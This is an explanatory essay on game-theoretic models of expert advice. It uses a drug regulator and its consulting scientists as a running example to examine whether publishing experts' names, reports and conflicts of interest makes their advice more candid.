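# Whether publishing outside experts' names and reports makes them more candid

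## What experts want and what can be made public

Many public decisions rely on outside advice. Drug regulators convene panels of scientists, competition authorities consult economists about mergers, journal editors send manuscripts to referees, and AI developers let outside organisations test their models. These advisers know things that the decision maker does not, and some of them gain more from one answer than from another. Since the early 1980s, economists have used game theory to work out how much a decision maker can learn from such people. Some of them study whether outsiders should see who gave the advice, what they reported and what they stood to gain. Publicity can discourage experts from hiding findings, but it can also tempt them to report whatever will look good later. In that case, the decision maker may learn more if the advice is kept private.

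### The regulator, the expert and the onlookers

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a new drug. The company's first trial went well, so the regulator will approve the drug unless new evidence counts against it. The regulator pays an outside scientist a fixed fee to run a second trial and report on the drug's safety. The scientist also consults for the company and will earn more if the drug goes on sale. Bourjade and Jullien (2011), in *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*, illustrate their model of advice with a case much like this one. They had the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly in mind, because the scientists on its advisory committees often consult both for the agency and for the companies it regulates.

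The regulator here is the principal, the person or body that consults the expert and makes the decision. The market for experts is everyone whose later opinion of the expert affects his income or standing, including other agencies, companies looking for a consultant, university departments and colleagues. They have no say over the drug, and they judge the scientist by whatever they get to see.

Bourjade and Jullien write what the expert wants as a sum:

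payoff = b·d + v·d + R·P

Here d is 1 if the regulator approves the drug and 0 if it does not. The first term is the expert's bias, b, the private benefit he gets from one decision whatever the facts. The second is the drug's value to society, v, which he also cares about and which is negative if the drug does more harm than good. In the last term, P is the probability that the market assigns to his being a good expert, and R is what he would gain if the market were certain of it. Suppose his bias is 5 and the second trial shows modest harm, v = −2. Approval is still worth 3 to him, so only the reputation term can stop him from keeping quiet about the harm. The regulator cannot fix this through his fee, which is the same whatever he reports. Bias can also run against approval, as when a scientist close to a rival company gains if the regulator turns the drug down.

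An expert's candour, which economists also call informativeness, is how much of what he knows his report reveals. It is separate from how much he knows. A mediocre scientist can report with perfect candour that his trial showed nothing. Bourjade and Jullien study only what the expert does with the result, not how hard he works on the trial. Valsecchi (2018) does the same in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of the field. Publicity might well change effort too, but most of these models cannot be used to find out whether it does.

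### How a report changes a reputation

An expert's reputation for ability is the market's estimate of the probability that he is well informed. The market revises that estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose half of all experts are good and get a clear answer from a trial 80% of the time, while the other half get one only 40% of the time. Nobody, including the expert himself, knows in advance which kind he is.

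Among 100 such experts, 40 of the 50 good ones find an answer, as do 20 of the 50 weaker ones. Each expert starts with a 1/2 probability of being good. Since 40 of the 60 experts with an answer are good, reporting one raises that probability to 2/3. Only 10 of the 40 without an answer are good, so reporting nothing lowers it to 1/4. It doesn't matter whether the answer is proof of harm or proof of safety, because both are equally good signs of skill. A scientist who hides a finding therefore lowers the market's estimate of this probability from 2/3 to 1/4.

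The arithmetic assumes that every expert with an answer reports it. If the market suspects that some blank reports conceal findings, a blank is weaker evidence of poor skill, and the expert loses less by hiding what he found. His best report therefore depends on the market's beliefs, which depend in turn on what experts in his position tend to report. In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the others do, and everyone's beliefs about the others' habits are correct. Economists measure candour in equilibrium, where the principal already allows for the expert's motives when reading his report.

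In a pooling equilibrium, experts' reports do not depend on what they know, so nobody learns anything from them. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that such an equilibrium always exists when messages are costless, even between two people who want exactly the same thing. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to make his messages mean anything, and the listener is then right to ignore them. A claim that a publication rule raises candour is therefore often about the most informative equilibrium the rule permits, and does not guarantee that people will reach it.

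The market may also care whether the expert is biased. His reputation for impartiality is the probability the market assigns to his having no bias. Valsecchi describes an early model, Sobel's from 1985, in which the decision maker does not know whether the adviser is a "friend" or an "enemy" but can check each piece of advice afterwards. Even an enemy therefore has reason to tell the truth for a while to build up trust.

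The same report can make an expert look more skilled but less impartial. Suppose the scientist gives only his opinion, recommends approval, and the drug turns out to be safe. He looks more able, but he may also look less impartial, because a friend of the company would have recommended approval too. In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) model both concerns together and find that more candour now can leave the decision maker with a worse choice of advisers later. An expert who cares enough about looking skilled and unbiased may report truthfully, but if biased and unbiased experts all tell the truth, the decision maker cannot tell them apart. Some misreporting would have exposed the biased ones.

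### What the public can see

A regulator can choose which facts about its advisers to publish. The simplest is the expert's name. The market learns from the name only that the regulator consulted him, but his reputation cannot change unless his name is public.

A report is public if the market sees it together with the name of the expert who made it. It is secret if outsiders never see it, or if they see it but cannot trace it to a particular expert, as with minutes that record the arguments at a meeting but not who made them. Leaving names off hides a good deal when the report comes from a panel of ten, but nothing when the regulator consulted only one scientist and everyone knows who he was.

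Conflict disclosure means publishing which outcome each named expert has an interest in. A regulator that wants to reveal less can use composition disclosure, publishing how many members of a panel lean each way without naming them. Both are meant to inform the market, since the principal may already know about the experts' consulting work.

Finally, the regulator may publish only its decision, which for a drug is bound to become public. If the market knows whom the regulator consulted, the decision still reveals something about the advice. In the running case, a rejection means that somebody found harm, and the scientist gets the credit. An approval is much harder to interpret, because it follows proof of safety, an inconclusive trial or a finding of harm that the scientist kept to himself. Real decisions are harder still to interpret, because agencies sometimes overrule their advisers.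 *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA followed its committees in most cases and that, when they disagreed, the FDA was more likely than the committee to favour approval.

The FDA's practice mixes these options. Anyone can download the rosters and transcripts of its drug committees, but less is public about members' conflicts of interest. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) traced the outside affiliations of the members who represent patients and consumers at 234 voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the money came from the maker of the drug under review.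 Members often did not disclose the ties at the meeting. They are supposed to report them to the agency, which can issue a waiver to someone who might appear partial. The agency issues such waivers at 27% of meetings and has never posted one. Kanter and Mankowitz leave open whether any of these ties changed a vote.

The public can also know more about one panel of experts than another, even at the same agency in the same month. In July 2026, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility*, seven members of one FDA panel had known ties to businesses that deal in peptides, while the agency had not yet named the members of another.

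A publication rule can change what experts write only if they know the rule before they file their reports. In one version of Bourjade and Jullien's model, the regulator names its experts at the start but reveals whose report contained a finding only after announcing its decision. The delay does no harm because the experts know the disclosure is coming. If a regulator instead promises secrecy and then releases ten years of old reports, the market learns a lot about the experts, but the old reports become no more candid, and the next expert promised secrecy has reason to doubt the promise. The same applies to rules about who may serve. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, has recommended that the FDA make public how it determines conflicts of interest among committee members, and the agency's parent department agreed. Published criteria can influence advisers who read them before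 joining a panel, while a finding about their conflicts after the vote comes too late to do so.

### Opinions and evidence

What publicity can achieve depends on what the expert is able to say. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication assumes either that an informed party can withhold the truth but cannot lie, or that it can say anything.

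Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check at the time, such as "In my judgement the drug is safe." *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) established the founding result, that a biased adviser who relies on cheap talk can convey only coarse information, in effect a range containing the truth rather than the exact value.

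To see why, suppose the regulator must set a maximum dose between 0 and 100 instead of deciding on approval. The scientist knows the ideal dose, every figure was equally likely beforehand, and his tie to the company makes him want a dose 5 points above the ideal. If the regulator believed his number, he would add 5. The regulator would see this and subtract 5, he would then add 10, and exact numbers would become meaningless. Vague messages can still be informative. In the most informative equilibrium he uses three: "low" for ideal doses up to about 13, "middle" from there to about 47, and "high" for everything above. The regulator responds to each with the midpoint of its range, roughly 7, 30 or 73. A scientist who knows that the ideal is 13 would like a dose of about 18, which is halfway between 7 and 30, so he gains nothing by switching from "low" to "middle". The regulator isn't misled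 and loses only detail, but that loss also hurts the scientist, who would often be better off if he could make the regulator believe him.

The damage grows with the bias. If the scientist wanted 25 points more than the ideal, his messages would carry no information. Sobel's survey gives the general result that, under one further technical condition, the ranges can be finer when the two parties' interests are closer, and both parties do better on average with finer ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, leaving the theorem unchanged.

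Hard evidence is information that an expert can hide but cannot invent. Trial data are hard evidence, at least where the regulator insists on seeing them or the law punishes fabrication. The scientist can call a conclusive trial inconclusive, but he cannot produce proof of safety from a trial that gave none. Bourjade and Jullien give a similar example from merger cases, where an economist with ties to the industry can submit a weak study with no significant estimates and withhold the strong one.

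A biased expert can withhold hard evidence by claiming that a trial was inconclusive, because the regulator doesn't know whether it really was. Shin made this point in 1994, as Bourjade and Jullien note. Sobel sets out the classic argument that hard evidence comes out without publicity, which holds only if everyone knows that the silent party has something to show. Suppose sellers can each prove the quality of their goods. The best one shows his proof. Buyers then know that anyone still silent is not the best, so the second best has reason to show his proof too, and so on down to the worst. The regulator's uncertainty about the trial breaks this chain, which leaves room for reputation to encourage disclosure, since an expert who reports an inconclusive trial looks less able to everyone who hears of it.

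The best-known result in favour of publication comes from this setting. Bourjade and Jullien find that a biased expert hides less when the market sees his name and whether his report contained a finding. The wider field is usually called reputational cheap talk, but that name can mislead here. It comes from Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), in which the expert has no stake in the decision and no proof to offer, only an opinion that the market will later compare with the facts. That expert's wish to look accurate keeps him from reporting everything he knows.

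## Theory: experts who can hide evidence but not invent it

Under certain conditions, a regulator can get experts to disclose all their evidence just by treating a blank report as bad news. Publishing their names and reports can make them more candid only when those conditions fail.

### Reading silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Customers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If his label reads "at least six", customers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best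 to state the true number, even if he is a monopolist who will never see these customers again. In such a market, a law against lying makes a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version for a salesman who has several pieces of data and chooses which to show. The salesman can always show everything, so he never gets a smaller order than full disclosure would bring. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits cannot overrate the product on average, so the orders are no larger on average than under full disclosure. Each order must therefore be the same as under full disclosure, and nothing that matters to the buyer stays hidden. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". It works because the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom noted that the buyer might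 not know how much data the salesman has, but did not explore that case.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer, given in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that a manager may have no forecast and cannot prove that he has none. In Smith's example of ordinary unravelling, students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and if they all have transcripts, they all end up showing them.

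Now suppose that half the students, good and bad alike, have no transcript. Under Dye's condition, students with averages below about 2.83 withhold their transcripts. Employers rate a silent student at about 2.83, because most silent students have no transcript and employers can't tell them from the weak students who are hiding one. If only one student in ten lacks a transcript, the cut-off falls to about 2.48. Unravelling also stops early when disclosure is burdensome. If the burden of showing a transcript is equivalent to losing 0.2 grade points, students below 2.4 stay silent even though everyone has a transcript.

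Shin extended the argument to people who hold several pieces of evidence, first in *News Management and the Value of Firms* (1994). In *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (2006), a manager runs several projects, learns some of the outcomes before investors do, and can prove any outcome he knows. If investors believed that he showed them everything, they would assume that an unmentioned project was still unfinished, so he could gain by leaving out the failures. Full disclosure is therefore never an equilibrium. Shin concentrates on an equilibrium in which the manager follows a "sanitization strategy", showing every success he knows of and no failures.

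Investors allow for this. If each project has an even chance of success and the manager has a 50% chance of having learned each outcome, an unmentioned project has a one in three chance of success. If he were certain to know every outcome, that chance would be zero, and investors would treat silence as bad news, as Grossman's customers do. Jiang (2025) says in *Module 4* that investors in the 1994 model also become more sceptical as the manager becomes more likely to know.

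The drug regulator is in a similar position to these investors. Smith says clinical trials fit Dye's model well because they produce verifiable results at times outsiders cannot predict. It is harder to believe that a company knows nothing about its own earnings.

Managers announce bad news more often than these models can explain, according to an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that Smith cites. Smith suggests managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. The estimate does not separate these motives, and a manager reporting on his own company is not an outside expert. Still, the estimate gives some reason to add reputation to the model.

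### One expert and a watching market

Bourjade and Jullien do so with a reputation for skill. In their model the regulator would approve the drug if it learned nothing more, so approval is the status quo. The scientist runs his trial and with some probability learns v, the drug's value to society. If he learns v, he can prove it or call the trial inconclusive. Otherwise he can only call it inconclusive. The regulator follows any proof it receives, and after an inconclusive report it decides based on what it now expects v to be. The market then sees who the scientist was and whether his report contained a finding, and revises its opinion of his ability.

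The expert's payoff is the sum introduced earlier, b·d + v·d + R·P, or bias plus social value plus reputation. An expert with proof of safety always reports it, because he gets both the approval he wants and credit for the finding. He also reports severe harm, because when v is below −b, the harm outweighs his private benefit and he would rather see the drug rejected.

Bias against approval doesn't change the regulator's decision here. A scientist with ties to a rival company wants the drug rejected, but a blank report leads to approval, so he gains nothing by hiding proof of harm. He might want to hide proof of safety, but the regulator would still approve the drug. Only a scientist who favours the status quo has a reason to conceal evidence, and only when the harm is mild. He gets b + v if he hides such a finding and the reputation gain R·P, which I call G, if he reports it. He therefore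 hides the finding when b + v is larger than G.

G is the premium R multiplied by the difference between the market's estimate of his ability after a finding and its estimate after a blank report. Let g be the share of good experts, H and L the chances that a good and a weaker expert find an answer, and m the average chance across both kinds. If everyone reports what he finds, the estimate is gH/m after a finding and g(1 − H)/(1 − m) after a blank. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by R gives

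G₀ = R · g(1 − g)(H − L) / [m(1 − m)]

With the figures used earlier, half of all experts are good, H is 0.8, L is 0.4 and m is 0.6. If R is 1, G₀ is 2/3 − 1/4, or about 0.417. The scientist is most tempted to hide a finding of almost no harm, because approval then hurts society very little and gives him his full private benefit b. He therefore reports everything if b is at most G₀, and Bourjade and Jullien prove that full candour is an equilibrium only in that case.

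The formula also indicates whom publication will influence most. G₀ grows with the premium R and with the gap in skill between good and weaker experts. For a given average success rate, it is largest when the market is most unsure whether an expert is good or weaker. A scientist whose ability nobody doubts has little to gain from one more finding, so publishing his name does little to restrain him.

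### How hiding feeds on itself

Suppose the drug's value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. One drug in three then does more harm than good, but the average value is 0.5, so the regulator approves by default. The market knows that the scientist's bias is 0.7, which is above the limit of 0.417.

If the market expected him to report everything, a blank would cost him 0.417, and he would hide any harm milder than 0.7 − 0.417, or 0.283. But the market can work this out too, and a blank then counts less against him. If the hidden values make up a share h of all possible values, the reputation gain falls to

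G = G₀ / [1 + h·m/(1 − m)]

About 9% of the possible values lie between −0.283 and 0, and hiding them all lowers G to 0.365. He would then hide harms down to −0.335, which lowers G again, and so on until the cutoff settles at about −0.345. At that point a blank leaves him with a reputation of 0.311 instead of 0.25, so he loses 0.355 by leaving one, which equals what he gains by hiding a harm of 0.345.

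In this example the feedback adds only a little concealment. It can add much more when experts nearly always find something, because blank reports are then rare unless experts are hiding findings. Suppose good experts find an answer 95% of the time and weaker ones 85%, the premium R is 3 and the bias is 0.75. G₀ is now 0.833, which exceeds the bias, so full candour is an equilibrium. But suppose the market expects the scientist to hide every harm milder than 1/3. Half of all blank reports would then conceal a finding, and he would lose only 0.417 by submitting one. Hiding a harm of exactly 1/3 would gain him the same amount (0.75 − 0.333), so he hides only milder harms, as the market expects, and this is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, between these two, he hides harms milder than 1/12.

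The three equilibria have the same publication rule, expert and regulator, and differ only in expectations. Bourjade and Jullien show that, under a standard condition which the uniform distribution meets, several equilibria can arise only when the bias is below G₀, where the expert could have been fully candid. They concentrate on the most informative equilibrium, which the regulator prefers. The expert prefers the least informative one, because hiding more evidence gets him more of the approvals he wants, and his average reputation is the same in every equilibrium, since the market takes into account how much he tends to hide. A regulator that starts publishing reports in a field where everyone already expects concealment may therefore gain less than it would in the most informative equilibrium.

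So far the regulator has approved the drug after every blank report. That is the right choice with a bias of 0.7 and the original experts, because a drug with a blank report is still worth 0.40 on average. It can be the wrong choice when experts succeed more often, as with the pair who succeed 95% and 85% of the time, with R back at 1. If the regulator always approved after a blank report, the scientist would hide every harm milder than 0.60, and the average drug with a blank report would do slightly more harm than good. If the regulator always rejected after a blank report, he would gain nothing by hiding evidence and would report everything. A blank report would then mean only that he had found no evidence, and the regulator should approve.

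In the only equilibrium, the regulator randomises. The scientist hides harms milder than about 0.577, which makes approval and rejection equally good for the regulator after a blank report, and the regulator then approves about 83% of the time. The risk of rejection makes hiding less attractive. An agency need not draw lots, as long as the scientist cannot predict its decision.

### What the market has to see

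The original example, with success rates of 80% and 40%, a premium of 1 and a bias of 0.7, can also be used to compare publication rules. The regulator's gain in the table is how much the scientist's advice raises the expected value of its decision, compared with approving every drug.

| What the market sees | Values the scientist hides | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| His name and whether he reported a finding | −0.345 to 0 | 0.088 |
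| His name and the regulator's decision | −0.515 to 0 | 0.073 |
| Nothing | −0.7 to 0 | 0.051 |
| Full candour, for comparison | none | 0.100 |

A fully candid scientist finds harm in 20% of cases (a 60% chance of an answer times a one in three chance of harm). The average harm is 0.5, so his advice is worth 0.1. Under complete secrecy, he has no reputation at stake and reports only harms worse than 0.7. These occur in 6% of cases and average 0.85, so his advice is worth 0.051.

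When the market sees only the decision, a rejection raises the scientist's reputation to 2/3, just as a published finding would. But if he hides the finding, the resulting approval lowers his reputation only to 0.482, while a blank public report lowers it to 0.311. The drop is smaller because a hidden finding can go unnoticed in a larger group. In equilibrium, about 90% of cases end in approval when the market sees only the decision, while 47% of reports are blank when it sees the reports.

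That reasoning does not depend on the uniform distribution, and it supports Bourjade and Jullien's general claim that a regulator should hide neither the expert's name nor the nature of his report. They give only a brief intuition for the claim and refer readers to a longer working paper. The claim does not appear in the abstract of the journal version.

Even with publication, this scientist still hides about a third of his harmful findings, but they are the mildest ones, so the regulator loses only 12% of what full candour would bring. Under complete secrecy it loses almost half. The regulator needs to tell the market only that there was a finding, not what it was, so the company's data can stay confidential.

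Less able experts can be more candid. Suppose the good ones find an answer only 50% of the time and the weaker ones 10%. A finding is now rarer and raises a scientist's reputation to 5/6, so he hides only harms milder than 0.24. The regulator is still worse off than with the original experts, gaining about 0.047, because these experts find so little. Bourjade and Jullien show that in general a rise in average ability can either raise or lower candour.

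All these figures assume one expert with a known bias. If the market is unsure of his bias, publishing it can make him more or less candid. Adding a second expert helps or hurts depending on whether the market can tell which expert found what.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that experts cannot forge evidence. Experts get credit in the market for any finding, so if they could forge one, wanting to look able would give them a reason to do it. A scientist with an inconclusive trial could invent proof of safety, get the approval he already wanted and gain a reputation for having found an answer. If every such scientist did this, proof of safety would become a much weaker sign of skill. Publication therefore works only if the data are also checked.

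Reputation can do harm when experts offer opinions that nobody can check. Pavesi and Scotti find that a biased expert has more reason to misreport when he has a strong reputation for ability, because he can more easily sway the decision maker. They conclude that a decision maker facing a serious conflict of interest may be better off with an expert who has a weaker reputation.

A proven finding also carries no risk for the expert in this model, since it can only improve his reputation. In Davies (2022), *Why do experts give simple advice?*, detailed advice is riskier. An expert recommends an action and can add a condition under which to take it. The condition is a useful guide only if he is competent, so stating it lets the listener learn whether he is. He leaves it out if he fears a fall in reputation sufficiently more than he values a rise. Bourjade and Jullien assume that their expert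 values every gain and loss in reputation at the same rate. A scientist who worries that others will fail to replicate his published finding is more like Davies's expert.

The market must also pay attention to blank reports. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of company earnings forecasts, shows in a model that managers disclose less when share prices do not fully reflect what their silence implies. Experts can respond in a similar way. If colleagues remember the scientist's findings but overlook his blanks, a blank leaves his reputation at 1/2, and he hides harms down to −0.533. That is slightly worse for the regulator than letting the market see only the decision. The regulator does better when onlookers notice blanks but never suspect concealment, because they attribute every blank to poor skill and the scientist then hides harms only down to −0.283.

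If the scientist had no concern for society (the term v·d in his payoff), he could still report everything whenever his bias was at most 0.417. But with a bias of 0.7, he would hide every harmful finding, however severe, whether or not his name and report were published, and the regulator would gain nothing from consulting him. At that bias, full candour would require a reputation premium R of at least 1.68. Concern for society makes a heavily biased expert report the worst harms, and reputation extends his candour to somewhat milder ones.

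Finally, the model assumes that only the market for experts rewards or punishes him, and that it cares only about ability. Bourjade and Jullien acknowledge in their conclusion that an interested party may also reward or punish him. An expert who hopes for future income from the company may fear retaliation for a bad report, or may keep quiet to improve his prospects. They do not model this, but the example shows roughly how much retaliation would undo the benefit of publication. Suppose the company can punish the scientist only if it learns that he reported harm. With a punishment of about 0.31, or about three quarters of the most that a finding could add to his reputation, he hides as much when his name and report are public as he would under complete secrecy. With any heavier punishment, the regulator learns more by keeping both his name and his report secret, provided the company cannot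 find out whom the regulator consulted.

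## Theory: experts who want to look accurate

Many advisers have no trial data to disclose or withhold. A panel member who has read the same file as everyone else can offer only his judgement. If people who hire experts will later compare that judgement with how the drug turns out, he has a reason to report whatever he expects to look right, even when his own information points the other way.

### Siding with the likelier answer

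Ottaviani and Sørensen start with a case that has two possible answers, which fits the drug regulator well. The drug is either safe or harmful, and the scientist forms a private good or bad impression of it, which may be wrong. Suppose good experts' impressions are right 90% of the time and weaker experts' 70%. Half of all experts are good, so average accuracy is 80%, and no expert knows which kind he is. The scientist has no stake in the decision and cares only about his reputation for ability. The market sees his report and eventually learns the truth about the drug, whatever he reported.

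If the market takes reports at face value, a correct report raises the probability that the expert is good from 0.5 to 0.56, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.25. He therefore reports whichever answer he thinks is more likely.

Now suppose everyone already believes that the drug is 90% likely to be safe. Out of 1,000 such drugs, 100 are harmful, and the scientist gets a bad impression of 80 of them. He also gets a bad impression of 180 of the 900 safe ones. A bad impression therefore means a 31% chance of harm (80 in 260). His reputation will average 0.35 if he warns the regulator, because he will probably turn out to be wrong, and 0.47 if he calls the drug safe. So he calls it safe, as does every scientist with a good impression, and the reports carry no information. Those judging him understand this and leave his reputation at 0.5.

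If experts' average accuracy is Q, truthful reporting is an equilibrium only when the shared belief in safety lies between 1 − Q and Q. Outside that range, an expert whose impression contradicts the popular answer still considers that answer more likely to be right, and pooling is the only equilibrium. An accuracy of 80% gives a range of 20% to 80%. Experts would need an average accuracy of at least 90% before the regulator could learn anything from their public opinions on this drug.

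If a scientist has no bias, cares at least a little about the drug's value to society, and makes a report that the market never sees, he has nothing to gain by hiding a bad impression. Suppose a safe drug is worth 1 to society and a harmful one is worth −4. Approving every such drug is worth 0.5 on average (0.9 − 0.4). After a warning, approval is worth −0.54, so the regulator should reject the drug. Acting on secret reports raises the average to 0.64, while with public reports it stays at 0.5.

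The regulator loses out because the scientist's standing in the market depends on how often the scientist is right, while the regulator needs to know about a 31% risk of harm. If a harmful drug did less than 2.25 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the regulator would approve it despite a warning, and the scientist's conformity would do no damage.

A scientist who cares enough about society may also warn in public. In this example, a warning benefits society by 0.54 and lowers his own payoff by 0.12 times R, the premium on a reputation for ability, so he can be candid as long as R is below about 4.5. Bourjade and Jullien model an expert with such a concern and point out that it weakens Ottaviani and Sørensen's result. Secrecy does not remove bias, however. A scientist who gains more than 0.54 from approval would withhold a bad impression even if only the regulator read his report.

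The complete silence also depends on experts not knowing their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if experts do know it, some information can get through however strong the shared belief is. In the drug example, a good expert with a bad impression now thinks harm is 50% likely, while a weaker one puts it at 21%, so a public warning becomes a sign of confidence. Good experts always pass on their bad impressions, and weaker ones do so about 56% of the time. If weaker experts never warned, a warning would prove that an expert was good, and the weaker ones would all start issuing warnings.

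The regulator's average is then 0.638, almost as high as with secret reports, because the warnings it misses come from weaker experts and were barely worth acting on. Experts with long careers presumably know something about their own ability, so the harm from publicity in practice probably falls between these two cases.

### Answers on a scale

When a question has only two possible answers, an expert can misreport only by giving the opposite answer, which is often too risky. Many questions have more than two, such as what the maximum dose should be. If the answer lies on a continuous scale, the expert can change his estimate slightly, and some small change nearly always improves his expected reputation.

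Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary smoothly and reveal something about ability, full revelation fails generically. This means that an arbitrarily small change in the shared belief, or in how the expert values reputation, can destroy any equilibrium in which the expert reports truthfully.

In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect. If everyone expects the ideal dose to be about 50 and the scientist's data suggest 70, he is tempted to report something lower, because an estimate far from the expected one makes his data look bad. The market would expect this and adjust for it, so exact figures would no longer be credible. Much the same happens with Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, but this scientist has no stake in the dose.

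How much detail experts can convey depends on the kind of signal they receive. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, work out every equilibrium for one family of signals and find that experts can convey at most two messages. They can indicate which way their information points but not how strongly, and if the shared belief is strong enough, they convey nothing. When experts speak in turn, early reports can strengthen that belief until later experts stop revealing anything.

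The regulator loses detail. If the expert values each gain in reputation equally, his average payoff is the same as it would be with full candour.

One exception is an expert whose estimate is either exactly right or pure noise. That expert does best to report it, since any other figure has no chance of being exactly right. Experts can also report truthfully when nobody has a prior expectation towards which they could shade their reports. Payments tied to the report could also restore candour, but Ottaviani and Sørensen leave them out of most of their analysis.

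In the model in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), an expert tells the truth when reputation determines which speaker is chosen. A judge must choose between two speakers, one who knows the answer exactly and one who knows nothing. Her own rough estimate rules out some answers. If it rules out neither speaker's answer, she has no reason to prefer either speaker, so she can favour the one who gave the more extreme answer. Extreme answers are more likely to be ruled out, so favouring them when they are not cancels the advantage of giving a moderate answer, and the real expert tells the truth.

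If answers run from −1 to 1 and her own estimate is off by at most 0.5, she picks the right speaker about 79% of the time. If she broke ties by tossing a coin, the uninformed speaker would give only moderate answers and this equilibrium would no longer hold.

This model fits a client choosing between two rival consultants better than it fits a profession whose members think more or less highly of someone. It also assumes that both speakers know which of them is the expert, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's scientist doesn't know how good he is.

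### What the expert does and how it turns out

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing an expert's action and seeing its consequence. An earlier version (Prat, 2004) gives the example of a fund manager who invests in either high-tech shares or blue chips, the shares of large established companies. The investor may see only the return, or may also see what the manager bought.

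The numerical example in the 2005 version fits this story. Tech shares and blue chips are equally likely to do better, and half of all managers are good. A good manager always gets a signal to buy tech when tech is going to do better, but his signal is no better than a coin toss when blue chips are. A bad manager's signal is no better than a coin toss in either case. A tech signal therefore raises the probability that a manager is good from 50% to 60%, while a blue-chip signal lowers it to 33%.

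Suppose the manager follows his signal and the investor sees both the purchase and the result. The investor then believes that the manager is good with these probabilities:

| The manager buys | Tech wins | Blue chips win |
|---|---|---|
| Tech | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Blue chips | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying tech never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so the manager buys tech whatever his signal. He picks the winner half the time, and the investor learns nothing about his ability. If the investor instead sees only whether the manager picked the winner, success raises the manager's reputation to 3/5 and failure lowers it to 1/3, so he follows his signal and picks the winner 5/8 of the time.

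Prat calls the manager's behaviour conformism, meaning that the manager ignores useful information and acts as people expect an able manager to act. Neither investment was more likely to succeed beforehand, but the manager buys tech because able managers more often get a signal favouring tech.

Prat derives the exact condition under which an expert will follow his signal when the principal sees his actions. Where a tech signal is the better news about ability, it can be written as

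E_blue / E_tech ≥ odds × F / H

E_blue is how much more likely a good manager is than a bad one to get the right signal when blue chips will win, and E_tech is the same advantage when tech will win. H is the share of all managers who get a tech signal when tech will win, and F is the share who get one when it won't. The odds are the prior odds that tech will win.

In the example, E_blue is zero and the right-hand side is 2/3, so the condition fails. If good managers correctly recognised 75% of blue-chip wins instead of 50%, both sides would equal 1/2 and managers would be just willing to follow their signals. Managers will therefore follow their signals even when one is better news about ability than the other, as long as the difference isn't too large. The same condition with the signals swapped applies when the blue-chip signal is the better news.

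When the condition holds, seeing the manager's purchases helps the investor judge him without changing his behaviour. When it fails, the manager makes worse decisions if he expects to be watched, and the investor also learns less about him. Once the manager has bought the shares, though, the investor always learns more by looking, especially in the lopsided cases where the manager would have conformed if he had expected it. A promise not to look is therefore hard to trust unless something like a law or a contract enforces it.

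If a drug regulator kept its experts' reports secret and published only how often each expert was right, a scientist with a bad impression of a drug believed 90% likely to be safe would still not warn against it. He has a 69% chance of being right if he calls the drug safe, so he would do so to protect his score. When good experts have the same advantage in recognising safe drugs as harmful ones, Prat's condition reduces to Ottaviani and Sørensen's limit, under which the shared belief must not exceed average accuracy. Prat assumes that the expert's signal is strong enough to change the best guess, which rules out the drug example. To get the warning in that example, the regulator would have to keep both the scientist's report and his score private.

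### Why the timing matters

The fear of a visible failure keeps a manager from always buying tech. Prat therefore finds that the two kinds of transparency are complements. The more likely the investor is to see the results, the more safely he can look at the purchases.

Suppose good managers recognise 90% of coming blue-chip wins. If the investor sees both purchases and results, managers follow their signals, so publishing the purchases does no harm. If he sees only the purchases, buying tech gives a manager a reputation of 0.52 and buying blue chips gives him 0.47. Every manager therefore buys tech, and the investor learns nothing from the purchases.

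Prat concludes that a principal should not reveal an action, or the intention to take it, before people can see its consequences. He notes that more than 30 countries have open-government codes, and that all of them allow some secrecy while officials are deliberating. In Sweden, citizens have no right to see the working papers behind a decision until the government puts it into effect.

These rules fit the theory only loosely. Governments have other reasons to deliberate in private, and a health reform may take years to show results after it comes into force. Drug safety data also take years to accumulate. If an agency publishes an adviser's vote immediately, people may judge him until then on whether he voted as an able scientist would.

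Prat also points to a 1992 finding that US pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds. Pension investors discuss strategy with their managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. Conformism could explain the gap, but the two kinds of fund have different clients.

### Warnings that prevent their own test

In these models the expert cannot influence whether the truth comes out. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study cases where the expert's advice does affect this. If an analyst advises against funding a start-up and nobody funds it, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. The same happens when a warning stops a product. A journal referee who gets a paper rejected is also unlikely to face questions about his verdict.

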